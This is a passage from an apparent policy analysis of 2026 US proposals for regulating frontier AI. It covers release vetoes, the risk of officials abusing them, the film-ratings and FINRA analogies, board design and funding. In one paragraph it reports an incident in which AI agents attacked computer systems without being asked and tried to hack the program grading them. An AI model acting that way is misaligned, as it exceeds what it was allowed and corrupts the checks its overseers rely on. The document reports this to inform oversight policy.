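The second premise is that a developer that waits loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI largely accepts this premise, since it expects AI systems that help build better AI to increase competitive pressure between companies and between countries. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone.

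Anthropic has provided counterexamples. It kept Mythos from the public in the spring, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the company delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. But Anthropic was ahead in the race by September, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and a leader can pause more easily than a company trying to catch up.

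The compulsory evaluation OpenAI proposes would remove part of this pressure, because every developer would have to wait for CAISI. But a developer whose model did badly would still have to choose between launching on schedule and spending perhaps months fixing the model while its rivals went ahead. The pressure would then be greatest on the company with the most dangerous model, and OpenAI's plan would leave the decision to that company.

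The companies disagree most about the remaining premise, that publicity will not stop a release. OpenAI relies on more than publicity. It opposes blanket protection from lawsuits, and a developer that had ignored a published federal warning would struggle to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier models that "have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation". As worded, however, that rule requires only that a model be evaluated, so a model with alarming results might still qualify for federal use.

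Publicity also works least well for the most serious dangers, because a full account of how a model helps to make a virus would itself be dangerous to publish. Lawsuits have a similar weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool but argues that it is not enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up". One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it.

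But the premise is untested, because no US developer has yet had to decide whether to delay a launch over a published federal warning about its model. OpenAI did hold back GPT-5.6 when officials asked, but the Commerce Department had just taken Anthropic's models offline, so OpenAI's decision is stronger evidence that developers fear a veto than that they respond to advice.

Even if all of this is right, a veto is worth having only if the government can use it competently, and OpenAI's case is strongest on this point. In mid-2025 CAISI had $10 million a year, while its British counterpart had started with £100 million, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. If an office this small had to approve every release, a shortage of testers would delay the whole industry.

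But Congress could combine OpenAI's deadline with Anthropic's power to block, so that a developer could launch when time ran out unless the agency had found a specified danger and ordered a halt. That would limit delays from the queue, but the agency could still reach mistaken verdicts. OpenAI's point about capacity is mostly a reason to wait before granting the power to block, and the company itself wants CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities later. Anthropic would accept a lighter start, so the two companies could probably agree on the first years of a law while still disagreeing about later ones.

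### Whether officials would abuse the power

An official with the power to block dangerous models can also use it against a company the president dislikes. One example is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the company over military uses of its models.

Anthropic challenged the government in court, with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court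 to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The designation concerned Anthropic's place in the government's supply chain. A release veto could cut a company off from all its customers, so it would be far more useful than the designation to an administration that wanted to punish a developer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes the administration as "fumbling toward using ever more drastic levers of state power" over the AI industry, and over Anthropic in particular.

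Amodei anticipated the objection in June, when he wrote that the power must come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic offers several safeguards for legislators to choose from. The agency might have to sue and persuade a judge before it could impose any remedy. It might be limited to the four grounds and barred from acting on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold models of equal ability to the same standards, and a developer could ask a court for a fast review. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, a temporary order could take effect at once and lapse unless a court upheld it.

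In June, an agency bound by these rules could not have acted on Amazon's report alone, because it would have needed an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The testers who examined Fable 5 before its launch had found no universal jailbreak. In an emergency the government could still have acted first, but it would then have had to show its evidence to a judge.

The Pentagon cases show that such protection would depend heavily on how Congress worded the statute and how readily judges deferred to claims about national security. Two courts considered similar action by the government against Anthropic under different laws and reached opposite results. Anthropic already carried the Pentagon's label in June, and the first of these rulings came in August. A frontier model held back for that long could also lose much of its commercial value, even if its developer won.

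Tying the agency to outside evaluators' findings has a less obvious weakness. If officials license and rate those evaluators, they can also put pressure on them. Assigning evaluators at random would help if the pool were large enough and officials did not control who entered it.

The danger of abuse would remain even without a veto. The government had no statutory power over releases in June, yet it took two of Anthropic's models offline and slowed OpenAI's launch. Under OpenAI's plan, the Commerce Department would keep its export powers and could cite a CAISI finding to justify using them. Unless Congress also limits those powers, developers will face a possible veto whether or not a new law creates one. Anthropic's proposal would at least set rules for a veto, but those rules would protect developers only if officials could not bypass them by sending another letter.

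### Two plans from outside the industry

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published its own blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would give the government more of the work than either company's proposal would. Federal examiners would test models and inspect each developer's safety practices from the start, the way the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private evaluators could take over part of this later, but only in areas where the government had certified that there were enough capable evaluators.

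ARI's proposed emergency power is broader than Anthropic's and works on a shorter timeline. Named senior officials could order an immediate halt to the development, internal use or release of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If this rule had applied to the order against Fable 5, the government would have had to go to court by the evening of 15 June or let the model return. The actual controls lasted 18 days without such a court review.

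A routine provision in the blueprint might matter more. Every developer's safety framework would have to state the conditions for stopping, and the developer would have to halt until any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate was resolved. On a strict reading, an examiner who doubted a safeguard could hold up a release without an emergency order or a judge. To limit the risk of a permanent mistake, ARI proposes ending the whole regime after nine years unless Congress renews it.

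The FAS memo is older and more modest. It proposes an enlarged office, "CAISI+", that would test models and warn the president directly about severe threats, but it does not propose a veto. It recommends that the White House study which further legal powers might be needed, such as a right to demand access to models.

The most useful part of the memo is its estimate that competent government testing would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. The office would need only a few hundred advanced chips, but it would have to protect them from theft by foreign states. The memo may budget too little for salaries. Mark Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year. At that rate, the technical staff would cost $80 million to $150 million a year, about as much as the memo allows for running the whole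 office.

### The companies' later proposals

The June proposals focused on the release of models. By September, Amodei was also worried about what models might do during development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he points to AI's growing role in building its own successors and to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program grading them. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent that kind of harm.

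Amodei therefore proposed placing outside evaluators inside each developer, with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished product. His precedent was bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to the arrangement immediately and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Under the rest of the plan, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek wider international agreement. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself, especially when the proposal came from the company that was winning.

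In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances. Stanton reports that Amodei now wants officials to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, through "a well-defined administrative process". He argues that the rules should be compulsory because a single company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well.

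A veto over training would give officials more power to harm a disfavoured company, because they could stop a product before it existed. Embedded evaluators might partly offset this, because they could testify in court with knowledge of the company's work and no share in its profits. No such witness was available in June.

Some critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right about the time required, no domestic veto would be enough.

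Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want developers to agree on these limits, with safeguards required before each step up. They call the limits "evolving", so the limits could rise as fast as the models' capabilities. The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the idea as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

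The proposal still goes further than OpenAI's position in June, under which a developer could have received a bad evaluation, published a response and launched anyway. Under the new principle, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing a threshold, and somebody would have to judge whether they were. If rival developers judged, Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel would apply. If a federal agency did, OpenAI would have accepted much of the veto it had opposed in June.

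## The case for voluntary ratings and against a national regulator

The best-known opponents of a national regulator are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until late March 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Both expect pre-release reviews to slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on, and fear that a few companies or officials would control AI. Sacks would prefer a voluntary scheme like the one for film age ratings. Zuckerberg wants developers to work closely with the government, but without a fixed review period.

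### Sacks's objection to voluntary tests

In May, Trump was about to sign an earlier version of the executive order on testing, which would have let developers submit models up to 90 days before release. Sacks helped persuade him to postpone it. He told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and delay new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

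The first part of this is plausible even if officials mean well. Once an agency has tested a model and found something worrying, the developer can hardly launch it over the agency's objections, even if testing is officially voluntary. The order Trump signed in June tried to rule this out by stating that the testing framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Fortune (2026) reported. Yet within a month the government had taken Anthropic's models offline and OpenAI was waiting for clearance to launch GPT-5.6.

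The events of June therefore support Sacks on the result, but less clearly on the cause. Officials used export powers to stop Anthropic's models, and they would have had those powers without any testing order. Dean Ball had complained of informal licensing, but he did not want to abandon oversight. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he proposed having government-certified auditors check each developer against its own safety framework, a proposal close to Google's plan.

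There is less evidence so far that voluntary rules turn into compulsory ones. Trump scrapped Biden's compulsory reporting rule, and the June order cut the testing window from 90 days to 30. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* describes a series of proposals that officials weakened after hearing from the industry. But one president's order cannot bind the next president, so a later administration could still do what Sacks fears.

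In July, Sacks saw some merit in Hassabis's industry body, at least compared with direct government regulation. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that by 21 August he was calling it a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" and warning that its voluntary standards could become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage. The two positions would be consistent if he prefers an industry body to a government agency but wants neither. The "Trojan horse" label is unfair to Hassabis, though, because his essay openly says that compulsory tests should follow.

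Sacks also calls a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a disadvantage against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". He accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. The term usually means that a regulator serves the firms it oversees, but Sacks uses it to mean that Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

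Amodei replied that his company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and leave smaller ones alone, Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* That is a fair answer for start-ups, which Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt, but not for a large company that is trying to catch up. Meta, which forecasts up to $145 billion of capital spending this year, could easily afford to comply, but it would have reason to worry about who wrote the tests.

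### Zuckerberg's case for wide access

Zuckerberg made his case in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July and expanded on it in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August. He argues that safety comes from a balance of power. In his example, one person with a superhuman hacking AI could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to find and repair the flaws first. He notes that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models when it dealt with a security incident. He thinks restricting what people can use would lead to centralisation and remove the checks that rivals place on one another.

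A serious objection to an industry-run body is that its most powerful members, probably OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would help decide what tests a rival's open-weight model had to pass. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so no such model could meet a seemingly neutral rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Companies that sell access to closed models could use such a rule to remove a free competitor.

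In July, more than 20 companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft's chief executive also endorsed Hassabis's plan, so he presumably thinks a standards body could treat open models fairly.

Zuckerberg's argument works better for cyberattacks than for biology. Defenders can use a hacking model to repair software, although many hospitals and small firms install repairs late. But a model that explains how to make a virus does not give everyone else a vaccine. Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical risks separately and calls for humility because there are few precedents. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a major problem. However, that record comes from a time when the work required scarce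 expertise, which a capable model could supply.

He proposes that developers give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so that officials can review the model and start repairing vulnerable systems before the model is finished. Developers would also lend engineers to protect critical infrastructure. He prefers this kind of collaboration to "a rigid process and review timeline" (quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*, 2026). But Anthropic and OpenAI were collaborating with officials in the weeks before the June freeze, and afterwards both asked for a more predictable process.

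Zuckerberg also thinks every developer should have an independent board, as Meta does, to approve its safety criteria and check each release against them. In *Manifesto Destiny*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) likes Zuckerberg's support for open models but doubts Meta will follow through. He points out that an earlier independent body, the Oversight Board that reviews Facebook's decisions about posts, has largely fallen short of expectations.

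### How film ratings work

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the large Hollywood studios, started the US ratings scheme in November 1968 with the cinema owners' association. Until then the studios had followed a code that banned certain material from films, but by the mid-1960s some were releasing films that broke it. In April 1968 the Supreme Court confirmed that states could keep material from children even if adults had a right to see it. The studios might now face separate rules in every state and city. Age ratings let them make films for adults while giving politicians less reason to step in. According to The Next Web, Sacks also says that the industry's standards forestalled more intrusive government action, and that Elon Musk supports the approach.

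A board of parents from outside the film industry watches each film before its release and votes on a rating. The ratings run from G, for all ages, to NC-17, which excludes anyone aged 17 or under. Fees from the companies that submit films fund the board. A company that dislikes its rating can appeal, or cut scenes and resubmit the film.

No law requires films to be rated. The MPA's members have agreed to submit the films they release in cinemas, but anyone else can release a film without a rating. Refusing one can hurt a film commercially, because many cinemas will not show unrated films. Cinemas also check ages at the door, so the scheme depends on them as much as on the raters.

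### Whether the scheme would suit AI

In one respect, film ratings are a better precedent than FINRA, because the film board sees almost every major film before the public does. The board's funding model would also be easy to copy.

A rating could determine who gets access to a model, much as children need an adult with them to see an R-rated film. OpenAI did something similar when it limited GPT-5.5 to partners in a "trusted access" programme. Cloud companies could enforce ratings, as cinemas do, by refusing to host unrated models, and banks could refuse to buy them. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the largest cloud services, also build AI models or invest in companies that do. They would be enforcing ratings against their own products and those of their competitors.

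The analogy with film ratings fails because parents use those ratings to avoid films that might upset their children, whereas an attacker would look for the model with the worst cyber rating. The people harmed might never have used that model. An open-weight developer that refused a rating would lose some corporate customers, but anyone could still download the model and run it privately without being checked.

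The raters would also need different skills. A parent can watch a film in two hours and judge it by common sense, but nobody can see everything a model might do, and some tests depend on government secrets. Sacks's version would have no direct government oversight, according to Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of the podcast on which he discussed it. Federal laboratories could still test models separately, but then a developer would again face officials who had the model and might object to its release.

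A later administration might also be able to make AI ratings compulsory, which is the same objection Sacks raises to the FINRA plan. Film ratings have stayed voluntary partly because films are protected speech. In 1970, federal courts struck down laws in Pennsylvania and the city of Kenosha, Wisconsin, that gave the industry's ratings legal force. It is unsettled how far the same protection covers an AI model's ability to find software flaws or design a virus.

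### What a month's delay would cost

Zuckerberg writes that delaying a model's release by even a month would add "significant risk to American leadership". In July he told an interviewer that 30 or 60 days might not sound like much but "actually is quite a meaningful amount of time" in such a fast-moving field, Quartz reports. As The Next Web points out, no one has published a calculation of the harms and benefits of a month's delay, but some rough comparisons are possible.

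In June, Sacks put the US lead over China at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). A month is between a ninth and a sixth of that lead. Suppose an American developer has a model ready on 1 January and a Chinese rival matches it on 1 July. A 30-day review would reduce the lead in released models from six months to five. If the next model went through the same review, the lead would still be about five months, because the developer would have kept working during the first review. The losses would add up only if reviews slowed development itself, for instance because the company earned less or learned less from its users.

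The American lead over China differs widely between fields, which a single figure does not show. Axios reported that by late June two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Where there is no lead, a month's wait could leave the released American models behind. Government agencies and selected defenders could still use a model during the review, as they did with Mythos, but ordinary businesses could not. Equal Chinese models also weaken the case for the wait because an attacker who cannot get the American model can use a Chinese one, and this seems a better argument against a review than the lost month.

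How long testing delayed a release would depend on when the testers got the model. After a long period of safety work, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished training. Developers move faster now, but officials had been seeing GPT-5.6 for about a month before its limited launch in June. Meta has accepted a delay for commercial reasons. In March 2026 it postponed a model code-named Avocado until at least May because the model trailed rivals on internal tests, according to *Meta Is Delaying Its ‘Superintelligent’ AI Model After Performance Issues* (Small, 2026).

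These cases show that government testers could often work while the developer was still doing its own checks. They do not show that waiting is harmless to companies, because a company that chooses to wait expects to gain from it. A 30-day review adds a full 30 days only if the developer would otherwise have released the model on the day it handed it over. Zuckerberg's checkpoints would shorten the delay further by letting testers prepare during training. Testers would still need time with the finished version, since later training and new safeguards can change what a model does.

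The one-month claim is therefore a weak objection to a review that starts early and has a firm deadline. It is a stronger objection to a regulator with too few testers and no deadline, which is the case Sacks has in mind when he talks about queues. A model that failed its tests could also wait much longer than a month if the regulator had a veto. Whether the danger justifies that wait depends on more than the size of the US lead.

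### Whether developers need a regulator to slow down

Kahn answers Sacks by citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a San Francisco sandwich shop must comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that regulation destroys competition, but it doesn't address the race with China. Kahn's other example is more relevant to that race, because the United States won the Cold War while keeping fairly strict rules on nuclear material.

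Some who are wary of compulsory vetting do not share Sacks's fear of voluntary tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argued in May that the government could arrange a voluntary testing period under existing powers, though it was unclear what authority the president had to compel one. Many of Trump's voters would go further. In a May poll of Republicans by the Future of Life Institute, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block any that threatened national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

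In September, Altman, Amodei and Musk called for slower AI development. Sacks responded that companies did not need the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. He also said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reported. He has a point, since OpenAI had paused parts of its work on a model called Astra in August because of cyber concerns, as Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported, and no regulator had made it do so.

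But OpenAI tightened its controls partly in response to the Hugging Face incident, after the harm was done. Yank-Jacobs (2026) notes in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* that Zuckerberg did not join the September calls for a slower pace. Sacks is right that the other three needed no permission to slow down, but none of them could make Meta do the same.

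## Who would pay for the body and control its board

Hassabis and Google both want developers to pay for the body that would test their models. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry because good engineers and large-scale testing are expensive. But the body might be too lenient with the companies that fund it. It might also favour the largest of them over their rivals, as Zuckerberg fears. If the government chose the board to prevent this, the president could use the body against companies he disliked.

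### How fees distorted credit ratings

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator, think the closest parallel is the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and sold them to investors, many of whom could buy only highly rated securities. The bank that created a security chose and paid the agency that rated it.

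If one agency was likely to give a low rating, the bank could go to a competitor. A strict agency therefore lost business straight away, while investors bore most of the losses from a lenient rating, years later. Without any bribery, these incentives led the agencies to give top ratings to many securities built on risky mortgages, which they had to downgrade in large numbers when borrowers stopped paying.

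The rating agencies depended on fees from the banks, which could choose who rated them. A single compulsory body would remove that choice, so the comparison is a weaker objection to the later phase of Hassabis's plan than to the voluntary phase, when a developer that expected a bad result could leave and withdraw its funding. The problem would return if developers could choose among private auditors, which is why Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random.

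### FINRA's record

Brokerage firms cannot leave FINRA for a more lenient competitor, so its record better shows the effect of industry funding alone. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the firms that fund it ahead of ordinary investors, Kahn reports, and whistleblowers say it has done little about problem brokers at the biggest firms. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low. He said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations".

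Much of the criticism concerns a rule that lets FINRA label a brokerage a "restricted firm" if the firm or its brokers have a long history of misconduct. A restricted firm has to set money aside for customers it may owe, and since June 2023 the label is supposed to appear in BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database. Nine months later, SLCG Economic Consulting searched the records of nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones and found no labels, according to Rozen (2024), in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*. Kahn adds that SLCG identified at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label, based on public records of customer complaints, regulatory actions and links to brokers from firms that FINRA had expelled.

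SLCG is not a neutral source, because it often provides expert witnesses for investors who sue brokerages. FINRA replied that its evaluation was still under way. The missing labels could also be explained by firms dismissing brokers with bad records, which they started doing in 2022 to stay below the threshold, after FINRA offered them a one-time chance to do so. The rule may therefore have changed behaviour before FINRA labelled anyone. Investors may not have been any safer, though, because a dismissed broker could look for work at another firm.

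In February 2026 FINRA designated a brokerage called Reid & Rudiger as restricted and told it to deposit $133,000. Within a week the firm asked for a hearing, which it got in April and lost in June, according to FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026). The case shows that an industry-funded body can discipline a member and give it a fair hearing in about four months.

However, the rule catches small firms more easily than large ones. One of its main measures divides the number of proven complaints and penalties against a firm's brokers over five years by the number of people registered there. A firm with 10 people reaches the threshold with two events, while a firm with 500 needs 50. A firm must also exceed the threshold on a second measure before FINRA considers applying the label. Financial Planning's *In FINRA's new crosshairs?* suggested that large brokerages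 might escape the rule.

SLCG's own figures support the same conclusion. *2024 Brokerage Firm Risk Rankings*, by McCann, Qin and Yan, covers 276 brokerages with more than 200 brokers each and reports an average rate of resolved customer complaints of 0.53 per cent. A large firm could have ten times that rate and still reach only about half of FINRA's 10 per cent threshold. The comparison is rough, because FINRA also counts events such as criminal convictions. The paper also found that, with few exceptions, the worst firms of 2017 were still the worst at the end of 2023. That looks bad for FINRA, but the ranking is relative, so the industry as a whole may have improved.

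Most of the evidence in FINRA's favour comes from FINRA itself. In an April progress report, FINRA (2026) points to updated rules and more work on cybersecurity and fraud. It certainly has enough money. In March, FINRA (2026) announced that its board had approved a $100 million rebate of 2025 fees to member firms. An AI body with a similar surplus could afford good testers, though critics of FINRA's enforcement might ask why FINRA gave the money back.

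Public funding would not guarantee a tougher regulator either. Bernard Madoff, once a senior figure at FINRA's predecessor, ran a $65 billion fraud until 2008. The SEC, a federal agency, failed to stop him despite years of warnings.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, compared several ways to make AI developers protect their models from theft. They judged that industry-led certification would do "medium-low" on both security and compliance, while rules enforced by the government would do well on both. These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. The rating for industry-led certification also assumes a voluntary scheme that keeps its requirements mild so that companies will join, so it counts more against the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning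 than against a compulsory body like FINRA.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's record is consistent with that. It punishes its members, but there is reason to suspect that it is more lenient with large ones, and nearly all the members of an AI self-regulatory body would be large.

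### A board with an independent majority

Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent. He wants winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and other experts to sit alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. In his essay, he says only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, and he does not say who would choose them.

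An independent majority would stop developers from outvoting everyone else, but it would do less to limit their influence outside votes. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists warn of "composition drift", in which a board's public members acquire conflicts of interest and gradually lose sight of the public's priorities. FINRA counts governors as independent if they have no material business relationship with a member firm. For AI, that test would also have to cover shares in developers, research grants and free computing time. Experts who pass it could still be hard to find. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most famous Turing Award winners in AI, each spent about a decade at Google and Meta respectively.

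The three companies planning their own authority face the same difficulty. 李 reports that their possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. For chief executive or chair, the planners have discussed people such as Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The planners had not approached everyone on the list.

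Thomas would be happy with a board more like the second group. The body's staff would draft the rules and run the tests, so he thinks board members need judgement and a willingness to challenge companies more than scientific distinction. He compares the ideal member to an activist investor. Such a board would be easier to fill with people who have no ties to developers, but its members would depend more on the staff to tell them when a test was too easy.

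### Elected seats and a levy on computing

Thomas proposes the most detailed rules for the board. Developers would elect the industry members instead of each getting a seat, so no company could count on having a seat it could use to push rules that hurt its rivals. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A new independent member would need majority approval from both the industry members and the sitting independent members, voting separately. The supervising agency could veto candidates but not remove sitting members, and terms would last longer than four years, so a new president could not quickly replace the whole board.

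On a board the size of FINRA's, a candidate would need at least seven of the 12 independent votes and six of the ten industry votes. Thomas wants this double approval because it would produce independent members whom the industry respects. But five industry members could keep out anyone they expected to be strict, without having to explain why. If the two sides could not agree, the seat might stay empty. It would help to set a deadline after which a neutral committee would fill the seat.

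Elections might not protect smaller developers much, because there are so few frontier developers. Thomas does not specify how members would vote, but suppose there were five developers, each with one vote for every industry seat. If three of them voted together, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might, they could fill all those seats and control the industry's veto over independent members. The independent majority could still reject rules that favoured the three, but smaller developers would have no one on the board to point out the problem. Proportional voting or a reserved seat for smaller developers would help.

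His funding plan is stronger. Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy and pass it on to their customers. A statute would set minimum and maximum rates, and the body would set its budget within those limits, subject to the supervising agency's approval. A developer that disliked a test result could not cut its contribution, and an unfriendly administration could not cut the budget below the minimum. The levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models run on American computers, although their developers would have no vote.

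Some of the money would still come from cloud companies with a stake in the results, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Their stake matters less if the law fixes what they owe. A levy only on sales could be a bigger problem, because a developer with its own data centres might pay nothing on the computing it used to train its models. The law would have to apply the levy to that computing too.

Even with the levy, developers could still influence the body through its staff. Thomas wants full-time staff who are loyal to the body, but he also wants developers to lend it experts to help draft the rules. Those experts would know the most about new models and would return to their employers afterwards.

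### Standards without industry money

The Council on Foreign Relations specialists think no board can solve this if one organisation writes the standards, builds the tools and runs the tests on developers' money. They would give these jobs to separate organisations:

- Neutral, non-industry money would pay for the standards, meaning the definitions of "safe" and "tested".
- Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks.
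- Public-interest institutions would do the testing. The specialists suggest pairing an organisation like RAND, which can handle classified work, with one like the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights.

Developers would sign a single agreement to fund the body for several years and to give its testers access to their models, including unreleased ones. A company then couldn't quietly withdraw its funding or its access while continuing to provide the other.

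This plan best addresses the conflict of interest that undermined credit ratings, because the people deciding what counts as a pass would have no reason to fear losing a developer's money. It would also make it harder for large developers to write a standard that only they could meet. But those developers would still influence the testing tools. If a shared system made it easier to test for software flaws than to test whether a model deceives people, testers would probably test more for software flaws.

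The specialists do not say where neutral funding would come from. If Congress provided it, the people writing the standards would depend on politicians. A foundation might have strong opinions. For example, Open Philanthropy, which funds a great deal of work on the dangers of AI, partly paid for RAND's report on protecting models from theft. RAND says its donors had no influence on the findings, and there is no particular reason to doubt that, but a developer that had failed a test would certainly bring up the funding.

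It may be harder to keep the body's staff independent of developers than its funding. In a *Lawfare Daily* discussion (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Nguyen complained that developers hire all the competent auditors and then ask why there are none. He and his co-authors want scholarships, stable careers for testers and rules on conflicts of interest, so that testing is more than a step towards a job at OpenAI or Google. One such rule could bar testers from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave, though this might put off good applicants unless the pay made up for it.

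### What it would cost

The body might cost about $300 million a year. That would cover 150 specialists at Thomas's figure of $1 million a year each ($150 million), 5,000 advanced chips rented all year at $3 an hour each (about $130 million), and secure buildings and administration ($20 million). The staff numbers, the chips and their price are illustrative assumptions, and fairly generous ones. The Federation of American Scientists thought a government tester could manage with a few hundred chips and at most $155 million a year.

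The levy rate needed to raise $300 million depends on how much spending the levy covers. Meta's forecast of up to $145 billion in capital spending this year gives a sense of scale, although it includes buildings as well as computing. If the levy covered $145 billion of computing nationwide, the rate would be about 0.2 per cent, and a company with a $1 million computing bill would pay about $2,000 more. The rate would be 0.6 per cent if the levy covered $50 billion, and 0.06 per cent if it covered $500 billion.

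CAISI had $10 million a year in mid-2025, a thirtieth of this budget and a tenth of FINRA's rebate to its members. At Thomas's rate of $1 million per engineer, that would pay for ten engineers and no computers, though CAISI could employ more people because federal salaries are much lower.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. A ban on past employment with developers excludes many of the people who know how frontier models work, though it may sound like a protection against capture. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control, and CAISI's troubles give that argument some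 support.

Cost is therefore a weak argument for letting developers fund the whole body. Congress could easily afford $300 million, although it has been reluctant to pay engineers what developers pay them. Writing the standards is the work that most needs independence, and if 20 of the 150 specialists did it, their salaries would come to only $20 million a year. An endowment of $500 million, earning 4 per cent, would cover that indefinitely without a yearly vote in Congress, and Thomas's levy could pay for the rest.

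## Whether pre-release tests can show that a model is dangerous

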